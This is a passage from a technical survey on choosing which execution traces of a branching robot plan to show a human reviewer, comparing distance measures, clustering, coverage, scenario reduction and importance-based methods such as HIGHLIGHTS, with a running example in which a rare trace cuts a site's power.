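For the robot, someone might choose the route, whether the robot clears rubble, and whether it cuts the power. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, of which the six traces occupy five:

| Route | Clears rubble | Cuts power | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | no | no | T1 |
| road | yes | no | T2, T3 |
| detour | no | no | T4 |
| detour | no | yes | T5 |
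| detour | yes | no | T6 |

T2 and T3 now count as the same journey, and T4 and T5 as different ones. Three cells are empty. Two of them combine the road with a power cut, so the reviewer learns that the robot never cuts the power if the road is free of rocks. The third combines rubble and a power cut on the detour, which the fence rules out. These conclusions require the complete tree, since a sample may have missed traces that belong in an empty cell.

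Distances and behaviour counts can rank the same sets in opposite orders. T2, T3 and T5 have an average edit distance of 3.3 and occupy two cells, while T1, T4 and T5 average 2.7 but occupy three. Abdelwahed and colleagues give a similar example with planetary rovers, where the features are the number of rovers used and the order in which they collect samples. One set of three plans scores higher than another on action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29), but it contains two behaviours and the other contains three. This doesn't show that the behaviour count is right, because the second set is more varied only to someone who cares about those two features.

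A behaviour count also ignores the size of a difference, so two cells that differ in one feature count the same as two that differ in all of them. To break ties, Abdelwahed and colleagues count how many values of each feature a set covers and let the user decide which feature matters more. *Polyscene* (2026), which applies diverse planning to writing future scenarios, uses a general definition that covers both distances and behaviour counts. Under this definition, a diversity measure is any function that gives larger numbers to more diverse sets of plans.

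Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, tried the method in three settings:

- For a story about Aladdin with five characters, the feature was who is married to whom at the end. The planner produced three plots with different endings.
- For the Scottish town of St Andrews, the features were scores for the sustainability and the diversity of land use. The planner proposed two layouts, both with high sustainability, one with fairly high diversity and one with below-average diversity.
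- For part of the first level of Super Mario Land, the feature was whether Mario kills an enemy or avoids them all. The planner found one way of getting through for each.

In all three cases, whether two traces count as different depends on the features chosen. In one of the Aladdin plots, Aladdin uses the magic lamp to cast a love spell on Jasmine before they marry. A plot in which Jasmine fell in love without a spell would occupy the same cell, because the only feature is the marriage. In the town, one band runs from 20 to 30, so scores of 21 and 29 count as equal while 29 and 31 do not. A feature is also usable only if a program can compute it from the trace. For the game, the researchers considered adding coins, mushrooms and the final score, but had trouble extracting these from the software.

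### Describing plans in the reviewer's terms

Named features can also feed a distance, and the user can then have both the number and the reasons behind it. Myers (2002), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, does this with a *metatheory*, a description of a planning domain in terms that matter to its users. It covers three kinds of property:

- *task features*, the kinds of activity in a plan, such as reconnaissance or refuelling;
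- *template features*, qualities of the methods it uses, such as speed or the risk of casualties, rated low, medium or high;
- *roles*, the functions that people, places and equipment serve, such as the assault force or the landing site.

The distance between two plans is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

distance = w1 × task distance + w2 × template distance + w3 × role distance

The task distance is the share of the two plans' task features that only one of them has. The template distance is the average gap between their ratings. The role distance is an average over the roles that both plans contain. For each role, the program finds the share of the people or things filling it that appear in only one plan. A user who cares mainly about equipment can raise w3, the weight on the role distance.

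Myers tested this on nine plans for rescuing hostages. For one pair, the program reported that only the first plan includes refuelling, only the second suppresses enemy air defences, and the first uses a satellite for reconnaissance while the second uses a ground team. This summary is much faster to read than two plans of dozens of steps each, and it omits unimportant low-level differences.

With equal weights, the distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.58. The three largest plans, which their developer had written as variants of one another, were between 0.08 and 0.15 apart, and the greatest distances were between the smallest plans and the largest. The two medium-sized plans were 0.31 apart, and one of them was closer to a small plan (0.17). Myers attributes this to real differences in strategy. The developer had no part in the research on comparing plans, so the agreement is some evidence that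 the distance matches an expert's view, although it comes from one expert and nine plans.

The role distance has the same fault as edit distance, but in how it compares teams. It counts every change of team the same, although replacing a "green" team with an "orange" one changes the skills available and replacing one green team with another changes nothing important. Myers suggests correcting this with a further distance between individual teams, which would mean more work for whoever writes the metatheory.

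### Who supplies the features

This design work can be considerable. The metatheory for the rescue domain has 25 features and more than 75 roles, and Myers calls its design "a bit of an art". Coman and Muñoz-Avila needed only one fact about each plan, but they had to understand the game's scoring to choose it. In the 2026 case studies, Abdelwahed and colleagues acted as the domain experts, so the studies don't show whether an author, a town planner or a game designer could do this work. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge the effort of designing features and leave learning them from data or users' feedback to future work.

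For the robot, an engineer could name the route and the clearing of rubble, but it might take the site manager to think of the power. If nobody does, four combinations remain. T4 and T5 then count as the same combination, and the program can report that T1, T2, T4 and T6 cover all four. The summary appears complete to the reviewer, although it doesn't include a power cut.

The behaviour count would not reveal the omission. A distance between traces can help, because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of features. After sorting the traces into cells, a program could look for actions that occur in some traces of a cell but not in others. In the cell that holds T4 and T5, it would find k and could prompt the expert to decide whether k matters. Adding every conceivable feature at the start would not work as well, because each yes/no feature doubles the number of cells. Soon almost every trace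 would have its own cell, and the reviewer would be back to the full list of traces.

No study seems to have asked people how different two traces are and compared their answers with these distances. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) came closest in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, where they studied whether a robot's plan matches what people expect it to do. They asked people to label each action in a plan as understandable or not, and scored the plan by the share of understandable actions. They then computed the plan's action-set, causal-link and state distances from the closest plan that an observer would expect, and fitted a statistical model to predict the scores from these distances. They applied the method to a simulated self-driving car and a physical delivery robot.

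Unexpectedness and difference are separate properties, since a reviewer might fully expect both T1 and T4 and still consider them very different journeys. But the same procedure would work for measuring difference. Researchers could show people pairs of traces, ask how different they are, and fit the weights of a distance to the answers. If these people included site managers, the weight for inserting k would probably be well above 1.

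## Choosing which traces to show and how many

To choose among traces, a program needs a goal as well as a way to measure how different two traces are. The goal can be to find typical traces, traces that differ from each other as much as possible, or a set that covers every item on a given list. For the robot's six traces, these goals produce different summary sets, some of which leave out the power cut.

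### Typical traces

To find traces that can stand in for others, Porteous and colleagues use *k-medoids*, which divides the traces into k clusters and represents each cluster by its *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. Many clustering methods use an average instead, but nobody can average "clear rubble" and "cut the power". For a summary set S, k-medoids tries to minimise

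cost(S) = Σ d(t, S), summed over all traces t,

where d(t, S) is the distance from t to the nearest trace in S.

There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten traces out of 1,024, so a program can't try them all. Porteous and colleagues use an algorithm called Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), which has two phases:

1. **Build.** Start with the trace that has the smallest total distance to all the others. Then keep adding the trace that lowers the cost most, until there are k.
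2. **Swap.** Try exchanging each chosen trace for each unchosen one, make the exchange that lowers the cost most, and repeat until no exchange helps.

With k = 2 and edit distance, PAM starts with T4, whose distances to the other five traces add up to 11. Adding T1 lowers the total to 4, because T2 and T3 are each one edit from T1, and T5 and T6 are each one edit from T4. No exchange lowers it further, and T1 and T4 are the best of the 15 possible pairs. In a larger plan, PAM can stop at a set that no single exchange improves, even though a better set exists.

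T1 and T4 show the reviewer that the robot has two routes, but not that it clears rubble or cuts the power, because medoids are central and unusual traces rarely are. Adding a third medoid doesn't reliably help. It lowers the clustering objective only from 4 to 3, and six sets tie at 3. Only two of them contain T5, so whether the reviewer sees the power cut depends on how the program breaks ties.

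PAM also needs the distance between every pair of traces. There are 523,776 distances for 1,024 traces and about 500 billion for a million, so for a very large plan the program would have to cluster a sample of the traces.

### Traces that are far apart

*Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) scores a set of plans by the distance between its two most similar members, so a set scores well only if all its plans are far apart. A reviewer who wants to see the extremes of a contingent plan can choose traces the same way.

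*Farthest-first selection* is a simple algorithm for this. It starts with any trace and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from its nearest chosen trace. The optimistic plan is a sensible start, since the reviewer needs to see it anyway. From T1, the farthest traces are T5 and T6, both four edits away. If the program adds T5 first, T6 comes next, because it is two edits from its nearest chosen trace and every other trace is only one. If it adds T6 first, T5 comes next. Either way, a set of three includes the power cut.

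The *covering radius* of a summary set is the largest distance from any trace in the plan to the nearest one in the set. A small radius means that every trace in the plan is similar to one the reviewer has seen. Farthest-first selection gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible for the same k. To see why, suppose it stops with k traces and radius r. Those k traces, plus one at distance r from the nearest of them, make k + 1 traces that are all at least r apart. Now take any other set of k traces, with radius R. Two of the k + 1 must share a nearest trace in that set. Both are within R of it, so they are within 2R of each other, and r can't exceed 2R. This assumes that a detour through a third trace is never shorter than the direct distance, which holds for edit distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for all such distances.

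The factor of two occurs in the robot's plan. With T1 and T5, T6 is two edits from the nearest chosen trace, while with T1 and T4, every trace is within one edit of a chosen one. Choosing T1, T5 and T6 gives a radius of 1, the best possible with three traces.

Farthest-first selection also takes little computation. To choose four traces out of 1,024, it needs about 4,000 distances instead of half a million. But it favours long and odd traces. If the robot's plan had a retry loop, a trace in which the robot tries 40 times to clear the same rubble would be among the first picks, and the reviewer would learn very little from it.

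### Covering every item on a list

A reviewer may want to see every action at least once, or every way the job can end. *Coverage* is the share of these actions or endings that appears in the summary set. A greedy algorithm builds the set by repeatedly adding the trace with the most actions or endings that the set still lacks.

The robot has ten actions. T5 and T6 contain five each, so the program can start with either. If it starts with T5, then T2 adds c1, d1 and d2, T3 adds c2, and T6 adds c3, which raises coverage from five actions to eight, nine and then ten. Covering every action takes all four of these traces, because c1, c2, c3 and k each occur in only one trace.

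Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set, but its k traces cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many items as the best k traces. Suppose the best k traces cover M items, and let the shortfall be M minus the number covered so far. Together, the best traces contain at least that many uncovered items, so one of them must contain at least 1/k of the shortfall. The greedy choice adds at least as many, leaving at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original shortfall remains, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee is stronger for small sets, at 75% for two traces and 68% for four.

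The set T2, T3, T5 and T6 contains every action but neither of the journeys that k-medoids chose. In all four traces the robot has to clear rubble or cut the power. A reviewer who sees only these might conclude that the robot never has an easy trip, even if T1 happens on most days.

If the plan is a tree, a set of traces that covers every branch must contain every trace, because the last branch on each path leads to a single end point and so appears in only one trace. For the robot, that means all six. Covering a list of items leaves fewer traces to read only when traces share those items, as they do with actions. Traces also share outcomes. If the items are "the site has power at the end" and "the site has no power at the end", T5 plus any one other trace will cover both.

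Merging branches can also reduce the number of traces needed to cover every branch. In the earlier ten-stage plan, the branches rejoin after every stage, so two of the 1,024 paths, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no", cover all 20 branches. Merging makes no difference in the robot's plan because the paths rejoin only after the robot's last observation.

### When the probabilities are known

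If someone can estimate how often each observation occurs, the program can give more weight to likely traces. Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with decisions under known probabilities, has a method for this called *scenario reduction*. An electricity company, for example, might have thousands of possible patterns of wind and demand and need a few dozen that its software can handle. Scenario reduction chooses the set that minimises

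Σ p(t) × d(t, S), summed over all traces t,

where p(t) is the probability of t. It then adds the probability of each dropped trace to that of the nearest one it kept. If all traces are equally likely, this is the k-medoids cost divided by the number of traces. Programs usually build the set by adding one trace at a time, or start with all of them and remove one at a time.

Suppose again that each check for a rock, rubble or a live cable has a 10% chance of finding one. The program adds one trace at a time, starting with T1, which leaves an average distance of 0.49. Adding T4 next lowers it to 0.19, then T2 lowers it to 0.10 and T3 to 0.02. With two traces, T1 represents 90% of executions and T4 the other 10%. These figures are worth showing to the reviewer, as long as the reviewer understands that T1 itself happens only 73% of the time.

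T5 comes fifth out of six because leaving out such a rare trace hardly changes the average. Scenario reduction is therefore a poor way to look for harm, as is sampling by probability.

The table shows the sets each method chooses from the robot's traces. Farthest-first selection starts from T1 and breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered trace.

| Method | Two traces | Three traces | Four traces |
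|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | T1, T4 | T1, T2, T4 | T1, T2, T3, T4 |
| Farthest-first | T1, T5 | T1, T5, T6 | T1, T2, T5, T6 |
| Greedy coverage of actions | T2, T5 | T2, T3, T5 | T2, T3, T5, T6 |
| Scenario reduction (10% chance of each problem) | T1, T4 | T1, T2, T4 | T1, T2, T3, T4 |

### When most of the traces are in one part of the plan

Porteous and colleagues count each trace once, so a part of the plan with many branches strongly influences the choice. Suppose the road had ten stretches and the robot checked and cleared each one separately. There would be 1,024 road traces and only three on the detour. With the no-rubble trace as the only medoid, the total distance from the traces to their nearest medoid is 5,150. Adding the road trace in which the robot clears all ten stretches lowers the total by 1,260, while adding a detour trace lowers it by 28. The program would therefore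 show two road traces that differ only in how much rubble the robot clears, and the reviewer wouldn't find out that there is a detour.

The number of traces on a route reflects how many observations the robot makes there, which is a poor guide to how likely or important the route is. One remedy is to weight the traces as if the robot tossed a fair coin at each branch point. The road and the detour then each get half the weight, and the best pair has one trace from each. Farthest-first selection is less sensitive to the problem because it ignores how many traces are close together. In this example it selects a detour trace by the third pick at the latest.

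### Choosing from plans that a program has already generated

Diverse planning, which looks for several different plans for one task, has a similar selection problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe a common approach, which they credit to Vadlamudi and Kambhampati. A planner first generates many plans, often the highest-quality ones it can find, and a program then extracts a varied subset. In *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, Katz and Sohrabi (2020) used ordinary planners to generate the plans and then chose a subset of the required size. In their experiments, this approach solved more problems than the best existing planners and produced better and more varied sets.

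The second stage can be greedy or exact. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (2023) describes a greedy method that repeatedly adds the plan that increases diversity most, and an exact method that finds the most diverse subset by mixed-integer programming. The exact method can take very long because the problem is NP-hard.

Many of these programs measure diversity by adding up the distances between all pairs of traces. This sum can be high even when two traces are almost the same. T1, T2 and T5 score 9, close to the maximum of 10 for three traces, although T1 and T2 differ in only one clearing step. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* uses the smallest distance between any pair, which would reveal the near-duplicates.

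For a contingent plan, the first stage is already done because the tree contains the traces to choose from. If the tree is complete, no trace is missing, whereas a subset of generated plans can be no more varied than the pool it came from. The purpose also differs. Someone who asks for diverse plans usually intends to pick one, but the reviewer of a contingent plan can't pick a trace, because the observations determine which one happens.

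Abdelwahed and colleagues object that generating plans and then discarding most of them wastes computation. Their planner finds a plan, records its combination of named features, excludes that combination and searches again. With the route, rubble and power features from the previous section, it would stop after five plans, one for each combination that occurs.

### Sets of scenarios for risk analysts

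The largest practical use of two-stage selection has been in scenario planning, where an organisation prepares for several possible futures without trying to predict which will occur. As with a contingent plan, the analysts can't choose the outcome. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for teams that manage business risks. Experts draw diagrams of causes and effects, such as high inflation leading to a weaker currency, and rate how likely and how serious each effect is. Analysts then select recent developments from the news. A planner searches for chains of cause and effect that explain as many of these developments as possible and end in a consequence for the business. Likely and serious effects have low costs, so the lowest-cost plans are most worth considering.

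To compare two plans, the program lists the facts that were true at any point in each, counts the facts that appear on only one list, and takes the square root of that count. The team tried several distance measures, and the experts thought this one gave the best scenarios. The program then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose most distant members are closest together. The user sets a minimum and maximum number of clusters, and analysts normally see three to six. In tests with 1 to 26 news developments, the system produced 2 to 5.3 scenarios on average, and each represented roughly 50 to 125 plans.

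The analyst sees a summary of the whole cluster instead of a medoid, with a graph that combines the cluster's plans. The system also lists *leading indicators*, facts that appear early in one scenario's plans but not in the other scenarios' plans. A robot's reviewer could use these too. For example, "rock on the road" is an early sign that distinguishes the detour traces from the road traces.

In a pilot at IBM, teams reported that about 80% of the scenarios identified effects on their business. This is weak evidence for the selection method, since the researchers collected no detailed feedback on individual scenarios and had no earlier process to compare with. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that clusters hundreds to thousands of plans within seconds and serves more than 70 IBM finance teams. An outside client estimated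 that the system could build a model and ten scenarios in about 11 hours, compared with about 3,800 person-hours by hand. Those figures measure speed, and most of the time saved probably comes from building the model automatically from documents.

*Polyscene*, published in October 2026, selects scenarios without clustering. The analyst names the *drivers*, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events. The program returns one scenario for each combination of final values that it can reach within that limit. The number of scenarios therefore follows from the model instead of being set in advance.

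In one case study, the drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs among six countries was at war. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program found five outcomes with a budget of four events, eight with five, nine with six and eleven with seven. The eight outcomes found with a budget of five events included wars between five pairs of countries. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States). None of the other ten pairs, which stayed at peace in every scenario, had fought by then. The match is striking, but the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

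In a second case study, on shipping routes, the Suez Canal scenarios included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023. They included no factory stoppages, although several European plants stopped in January 2024. A stoppage takes more than five events in the model, so the limit on scenario length excluded it. A limit on trace length would likewise hide problems that arise late in a contingent plan.

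Showing only one scenario for each outcome can also mislead. *Polyscene* keeps the first one its solver finds. In its scenario for the Suez diversion, an accident blocks the canal and the authorities later clear it, but the real ships diverted to avoid attacks. An analyst would learn that ships might divert, but would prepare for the wrong cause. *Polyscene* also drops every scenario that ends as the organisation already expects. This makes sense for people who need to question their assumptions, but someone reviewing a robot's plan also has to see the expected journey.

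### How many traces to show

Porteous and colleagues suggest the *average silhouette score* as a default way to choose k. For each trace t, let a(t) be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b(t) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(t) = (b(t) − a(t)) / max(a(t), b(t))

The score is close to 1 if t is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is nearer to another. A trace alone in its cluster scores 0. With two clusters, T1 has a = 1 and b = (3 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.67, so its score is 0.73. The average over all six traces is about 0.64. The best average with three clusters is 0.40, and with four it is 0.32, so the default for the robot is two clusters.

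The IBM system uses the *Dunn index*, which divides the smallest distance between two clusters by the largest distance within one. On the robot's edit distances, two clusters also do best by this index, scoring 1.5, compared with at most 1 for any larger number.

Neither measure works for a single cluster, because there is no other cluster to compare it with. Porteous and colleagues first apply a test from a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart to decide whether there is more than one cluster. The test compares the squared spread of the data before and after splitting it in two. Any split reduces the spread, so the test checks whether the reduction is larger than expected for a single cluster. For the robot, the spread falls from 22.5 to 4 if we use edit distances in place of geometric ones, which suggests two clusters. But the test's threshold assumes points scattered in a bell-shaped cloud, which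 doesn't describe sequences of actions, and six sequences are too few for a reliable test.

All these scores measure how the traces cluster and don't account for what the reviewer needs. Porteous and colleagues say that k should also depend on the application, how well the user needs to understand the plan, and how serious a wrong action would be. In their user study, they set k by hand so that two groups of participants would see similar numbers of traces.

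The reviewer's time limits how many traces to show. At 30 seconds per trace, a reviewer can read ten in five minutes, with no time left to compare them. People who write scenarios by hand usually produce fewer, typically three to five per workshop according to *Polyscene*.

An experiment with twelve volunteers at a US Air Force base provides some evidence on how many alternatives people can use. Each time, the volunteers had 30 seconds to choose one of eight courses of action for a vehicle, which differed in quality, time, fuel and the chance that an enemy would detect the vehicle. An automated assistant ranked the courses, and the screen displayed its top one, its top four or all eight. Volunteers could look up the details of the rest.

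- When the assistant ignored the risk of detection, volunteers scored lower with one course on display than with four.
- Scores with four and eight courses did not differ significantly.
- Volunteers chose fastest with four, about three seconds faster than with eight. They were slowest with one, probably because they kept looking up the others.
- When the assistant took all four factors into account, volunteers had more detections with eight courses on display than with one or four.
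- Seven volunteers preferred four courses and four preferred eight. The last one's preference depended on the assistant.

This supports showing several alternatives instead of one and slightly favours four over eight, but it doesn't establish a number for contingent plans. Each course of action consisted of four values on a chart, which are much quicker to take in than a sequence of steps. The volunteers were also looking for the best option, whereas a plan's reviewer has to understand every option shown. Nine of the twelve said they liked being able to change the number on display, and a program that summarises plans could easily allow this too.

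When the stakes are high, showing more traces can be an inefficient way to include the one that matters. Scenario reduction, for example, includes the power cut only when k is 5. A program could also combine two aims by starting with the typical traces T1 and T4 and choosing any others for coverage. T1 and T4 contain six of the ten actions, and each of the other four traces adds exactly one of the missing four. The greedy algorithm is therefore as likely to add a trace with some rubble as the one in which the robot cuts the site's power.

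## Making sure that rare and dangerous branches are shown

With two traces, the default number for the robot's plan, k-medoids chooses T1 and T4. A reviewer who sees only these may approve the plan without learning that the robot can cut the power to the whole site. The algorithm has worked correctly in leaving out T5, because it chooses traces that are typical of their clusters, and T5 is atypical.

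A small example shows why this happens so easily. Suppose a cluster contains one plain journey and n variants of it, each with a different extra step. The plain journey is one edit from every variant, so its total distance to the others is n. Each variant is one edit from the plain journey and two from each of the other n − 1 variants, for a total of 2n − 1. With ten variants, the totals are 10 and 19. The plain journey is the medoid whenever there are at least two variants, whether the extra step clears some rubble or cuts power to the site. A trace with a power cut could be the medoid only if power cuts were common in its cluster.

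### Why simulating more runs doesn't help

A program could instead simulate the plan many times and show the reviewer some of the runs. Suppose there is a rock on the road one time in five and, independently, the cable is live one time in ten. The robot then cuts the power on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of its journeys. The probability that none of ten simulated runs includes the power cut is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

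In general, N runs include an event of probability p at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the program needs

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. For the power cut, this means 149 runs. For an event that happens once in a thousand journeys, it means 2,995. Yet a robot that makes 250 journeys a year would cut the power about five times a year.

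A computer can simulate 149 runs quickly, but a reviewer would need about 75 minutes to read them, and only about three would include a power cut. Removing duplicates leaves at most six traces, but the program still has to choose among them, and if it uses k-medoids, it drops T5 again. The figure of 149 also depends on someone's estimate of the probabilities. If the cable is live one time in a hundred, the program needs about 1,500 runs.

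Deliberately searching for failures usually works better than testing at random. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared random testing with two *fuzzers*, programs that create new test cases by altering earlier ones. The fuzzers found more faults in every case study except Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where all three methods did equally well. If the plan exists as a complete tree, fuzzing is unnecessary because a program can search the tree directly for the power cut.

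### Rules that put a trace in the summary

A *must-show rule* includes a trace because of what happens in it, even if the selection method would not choose it. For the robot, the rule might be to show at least one trace that contains k, if there is one. Such rules suit actions that are irreversible, expensive, or forbidden at the site. If the plan contains a forbidden action, a reviewer who sees it in a trace has grounds to reject the plan.

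Someone has to write the list, but a program can suggest entries by searching the task description for facts that some action removes and no action restores. It would suggest cutting the power, because the robot can't turn the power back on, and clearing rubble, because the robot can't put the rubble back. The site manager can quickly delete the rubble entry, which is much easier than thinking of the power entry unprompted.

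A dangerous action may occur in hundreds of traces, and showing all of them would make everything else hard to find. One trace is enough for each cause. If the robot might cut the power because of a live cable or a flooded trench, the reviewer needs one example of each, since the two call for different precautions. Among traces with the same cause, the best one usually has the fewest other complications, so that the reviewer can see what led to the power cut.

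The rule can make a very short summary worse. If the program must include T5 and may show only one other trace, the best choice is T1, and the total distance from the traces to their nearest representative rises from 4 to 5. The increase is small, but people who see only T1 and T5 may conclude that the robot cuts the power whenever it takes the detour. With three traces, the set of T1, T4 and T5 ties for the lowest total, so including T5 does not increase the distance.

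Another remedy is to show the trace with the highest total cost. A program can find it by working backwards from the end points, much as it does to count paths. At each step it adds the cost of the action, and at each branch point it keeps the higher total.

Which trace is worst depends entirely on the score given to each action. Suppose the robot needs 5 minutes for each drive, 20 to clear rubble, 2 to cut the power and 60 to build. T6, in which it clears rubble, then takes 95 minutes, and T5, in which it cuts the power, takes 77, so T6 is the worst trace by time. For the program to show T5, someone must add a penalty for the loss of power, or the program must keep separate totals for working time and for harm to the site and show the worst trace for each.

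A summary can also reserve a fixed share of its places, such as two out of five, for dangerous traces. This keeps dangerous and ordinary traces from crowding each other out. If the rules pick out more traces than there are reserved places, the summary should include the number left out and the names of the actions in them. If the rules pick out none, the reserved places should go to ordinary traces, because always filling them with the two "riskiest" traces would make a harmless plan look dangerous.

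### Finding the moments when a choice matters

All these remedies need a list of dangerous actions or a table of costs. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns from rewards for what it does, already has estimates that can serve instead. Its *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use these values to define the importance of a state:

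I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a available in s

A state is unimportant if every action leads to much the same result, as when a driver chooses between two streets that take equally long. A driver about to miss a motorway exit is in an important state.

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent runs in simulation:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
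2. If the summary has room, it adds the state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, which it then removes.
3. It saves the states just before and after as a short clip, because a single moment may make no sense without them.
4. It lets a set number of states pass before it considers another, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and limited the summary to five clips, at least 50 states apart. Each clip has 40 states, ten of which come after the important state. The basic algorithm can fill all five clips with nearly identical emergencies. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if it is different from the others.

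They tested both on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, made by the same method, and chose one agent to play for them. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each right answer. Every participant saw summaries from all the methods.

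In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with five random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the comparison of medium difficulty, between the second-best agent and the best. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly beat HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

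Participants could not always tell when a summary had helped them. In the medium comparison of the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary don't know what it has left out.

A later result is less favourable. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS helped more than clips of frequently visited states among the 159 participants who watched Pac-Man, but made no significant difference among the 127 who watched a driving simulation. The researchers suggest that there were few distinct ways to behave on the simulated motorway, which would make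 the choice of moments matter little.

These studies are good evidence that showing people important moments can help them compare agents. But no participant had to find a rare, harmful action before approving a plan. The method is weak at that task because it can select only moments that occur in its simulations. If the robot's plan is simulated fifty times, there is a 36% chance that the power cut never occurs, however important that moment is.

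The other weakness is how HIGHLIGHTS defines importance. The robot can't drive over a live cable, because the planner's description of e2 requires a dead one. If it can't turn back either, cutting the power is the only action available. The best and worst actions are then the same, so the importance is zero and HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the moment when the site loses power. The measure finds states in which the agent could make a serious mistake, but a reviewer also wants to know about harm the agent does because it has no alternative.

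Importance also depends on the agent's estimates, which may be wrong if it was poorly trained. In a state with many actions, the worst action may be so bad that the agent would never come close to choosing it. For Pac-Man, where several of the nine actions are redundant, Septon and colleagues subtracted the second-best value from the best, instead of subtracting the worst.

### Ranking whole traces by importance

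A newer method scores entire courses of action. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the importance of each state by a second factor and average the result over the trajectory, which is their word for a trace:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) × Σ [max Q − min Q] × R(s, a), summed over the steps of τ

They tried several versions of the factor R. The best one measures how close the agent is to its goal by comparing the value of the current state with that of the final state.

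They tested the ranking on trajectories collected throughout training, which included good and bad attempts. In the Lunar Lander simulation, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Without R, the top five averaged 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

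The researchers then took the best trajectory, forced the agent to choose a different action at each point along it, and let the agent continue from there. In Acrobot, every detour took longer than the original. For the trajectory chosen without R, some detours were shorter, so that trajectory was not the best available. The comparison gives a user a concrete reason why the agent went this way and not another.

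The ranking is poorly suited to finding danger, though, because it rewards success and so would favour a trace like T1. Averaging also dilutes a single critical moment. A trace with one step of importance 100 and 49 steps of importance 0 scores 2, below a trace with importance 3 at every step. A program looking for danger should score each trace by its highest value instead. The method also does little to distinguish between the trajectories of a fully trained agent, because most of them are equally good.

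### What can replace action values in a contingent plan

Porteous and colleagues considered using importance for their construction robot but decided against it. HIGHLIGHTS measures importance by comparing the expected rewards of actions, which a planner that builds a branching plan doesn't calculate. The closest substitute they found was *solvability*, whether the agent can still reach the goal. An action would count as 1 if it kept the goal reachable and 0 if it didn't, so a state would be important if it offered both kinds of action. But solvability was not an interesting feature of their problems. If the robot can always recover, every action counts as 1 and no state stands out.

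Safety can be used instead of solvability. Schmalz and Jain call a state *unsafe* if no policy can guarantee avoiding the fail states from there. A *fault* is an action taken in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one, so it is the last point at which the agent could have been sure of avoiding the fail states. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, use this idea to test learned policies. Their method finds paths to fail states and then checks the states along each path to locate the fault.

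Suppose "the site has no power" is a fail state. If the robot can wait when it finds a live cable, the state is still safe, and the fault is k. If the robot can't stop once it is on the detour, it can no longer avoid the power cut when it finds a live cable. The fault is then e1, the step onto the detour, which the robot takes before it knows whether the cable is live. A clip that began at the power cut would then leave out the decision that made it unavoidable, so the reviewer needs to see the trace from the rock onwards.

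A program can also measure how much each observation matters, which may be more useful to someone who can't choose the robot's actions but can inspect the site. At each branch point, it finds the worst cost that can follow each answer and takes the difference between them. The table uses an assumed cost of 100 for cutting the power and 1 for every other action.

| Observation | Worst cost if yes | Worst cost if no | Difference |
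|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on the road? | 104 | 4 | 100 |
| Cable live? | 103 | 4 | 99 |
| Rubble on the first stretch? | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rubble on the second stretch? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rubble on the detour? | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two large differences lead directly to T5 and show the site manager what to check before the robot sets out. Like the worst trace, they depend on the cost assigned to a power cut. If k has a cost of 1, like everything else, the difference at the cable falls to zero.

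### What only a check of every branch can prove

One trace is enough to show that a plan can cut the power, but showing that it never does requires traces that cover the whole plan. A reviewer who needs to know that something never happens needs a program that checks every branch.

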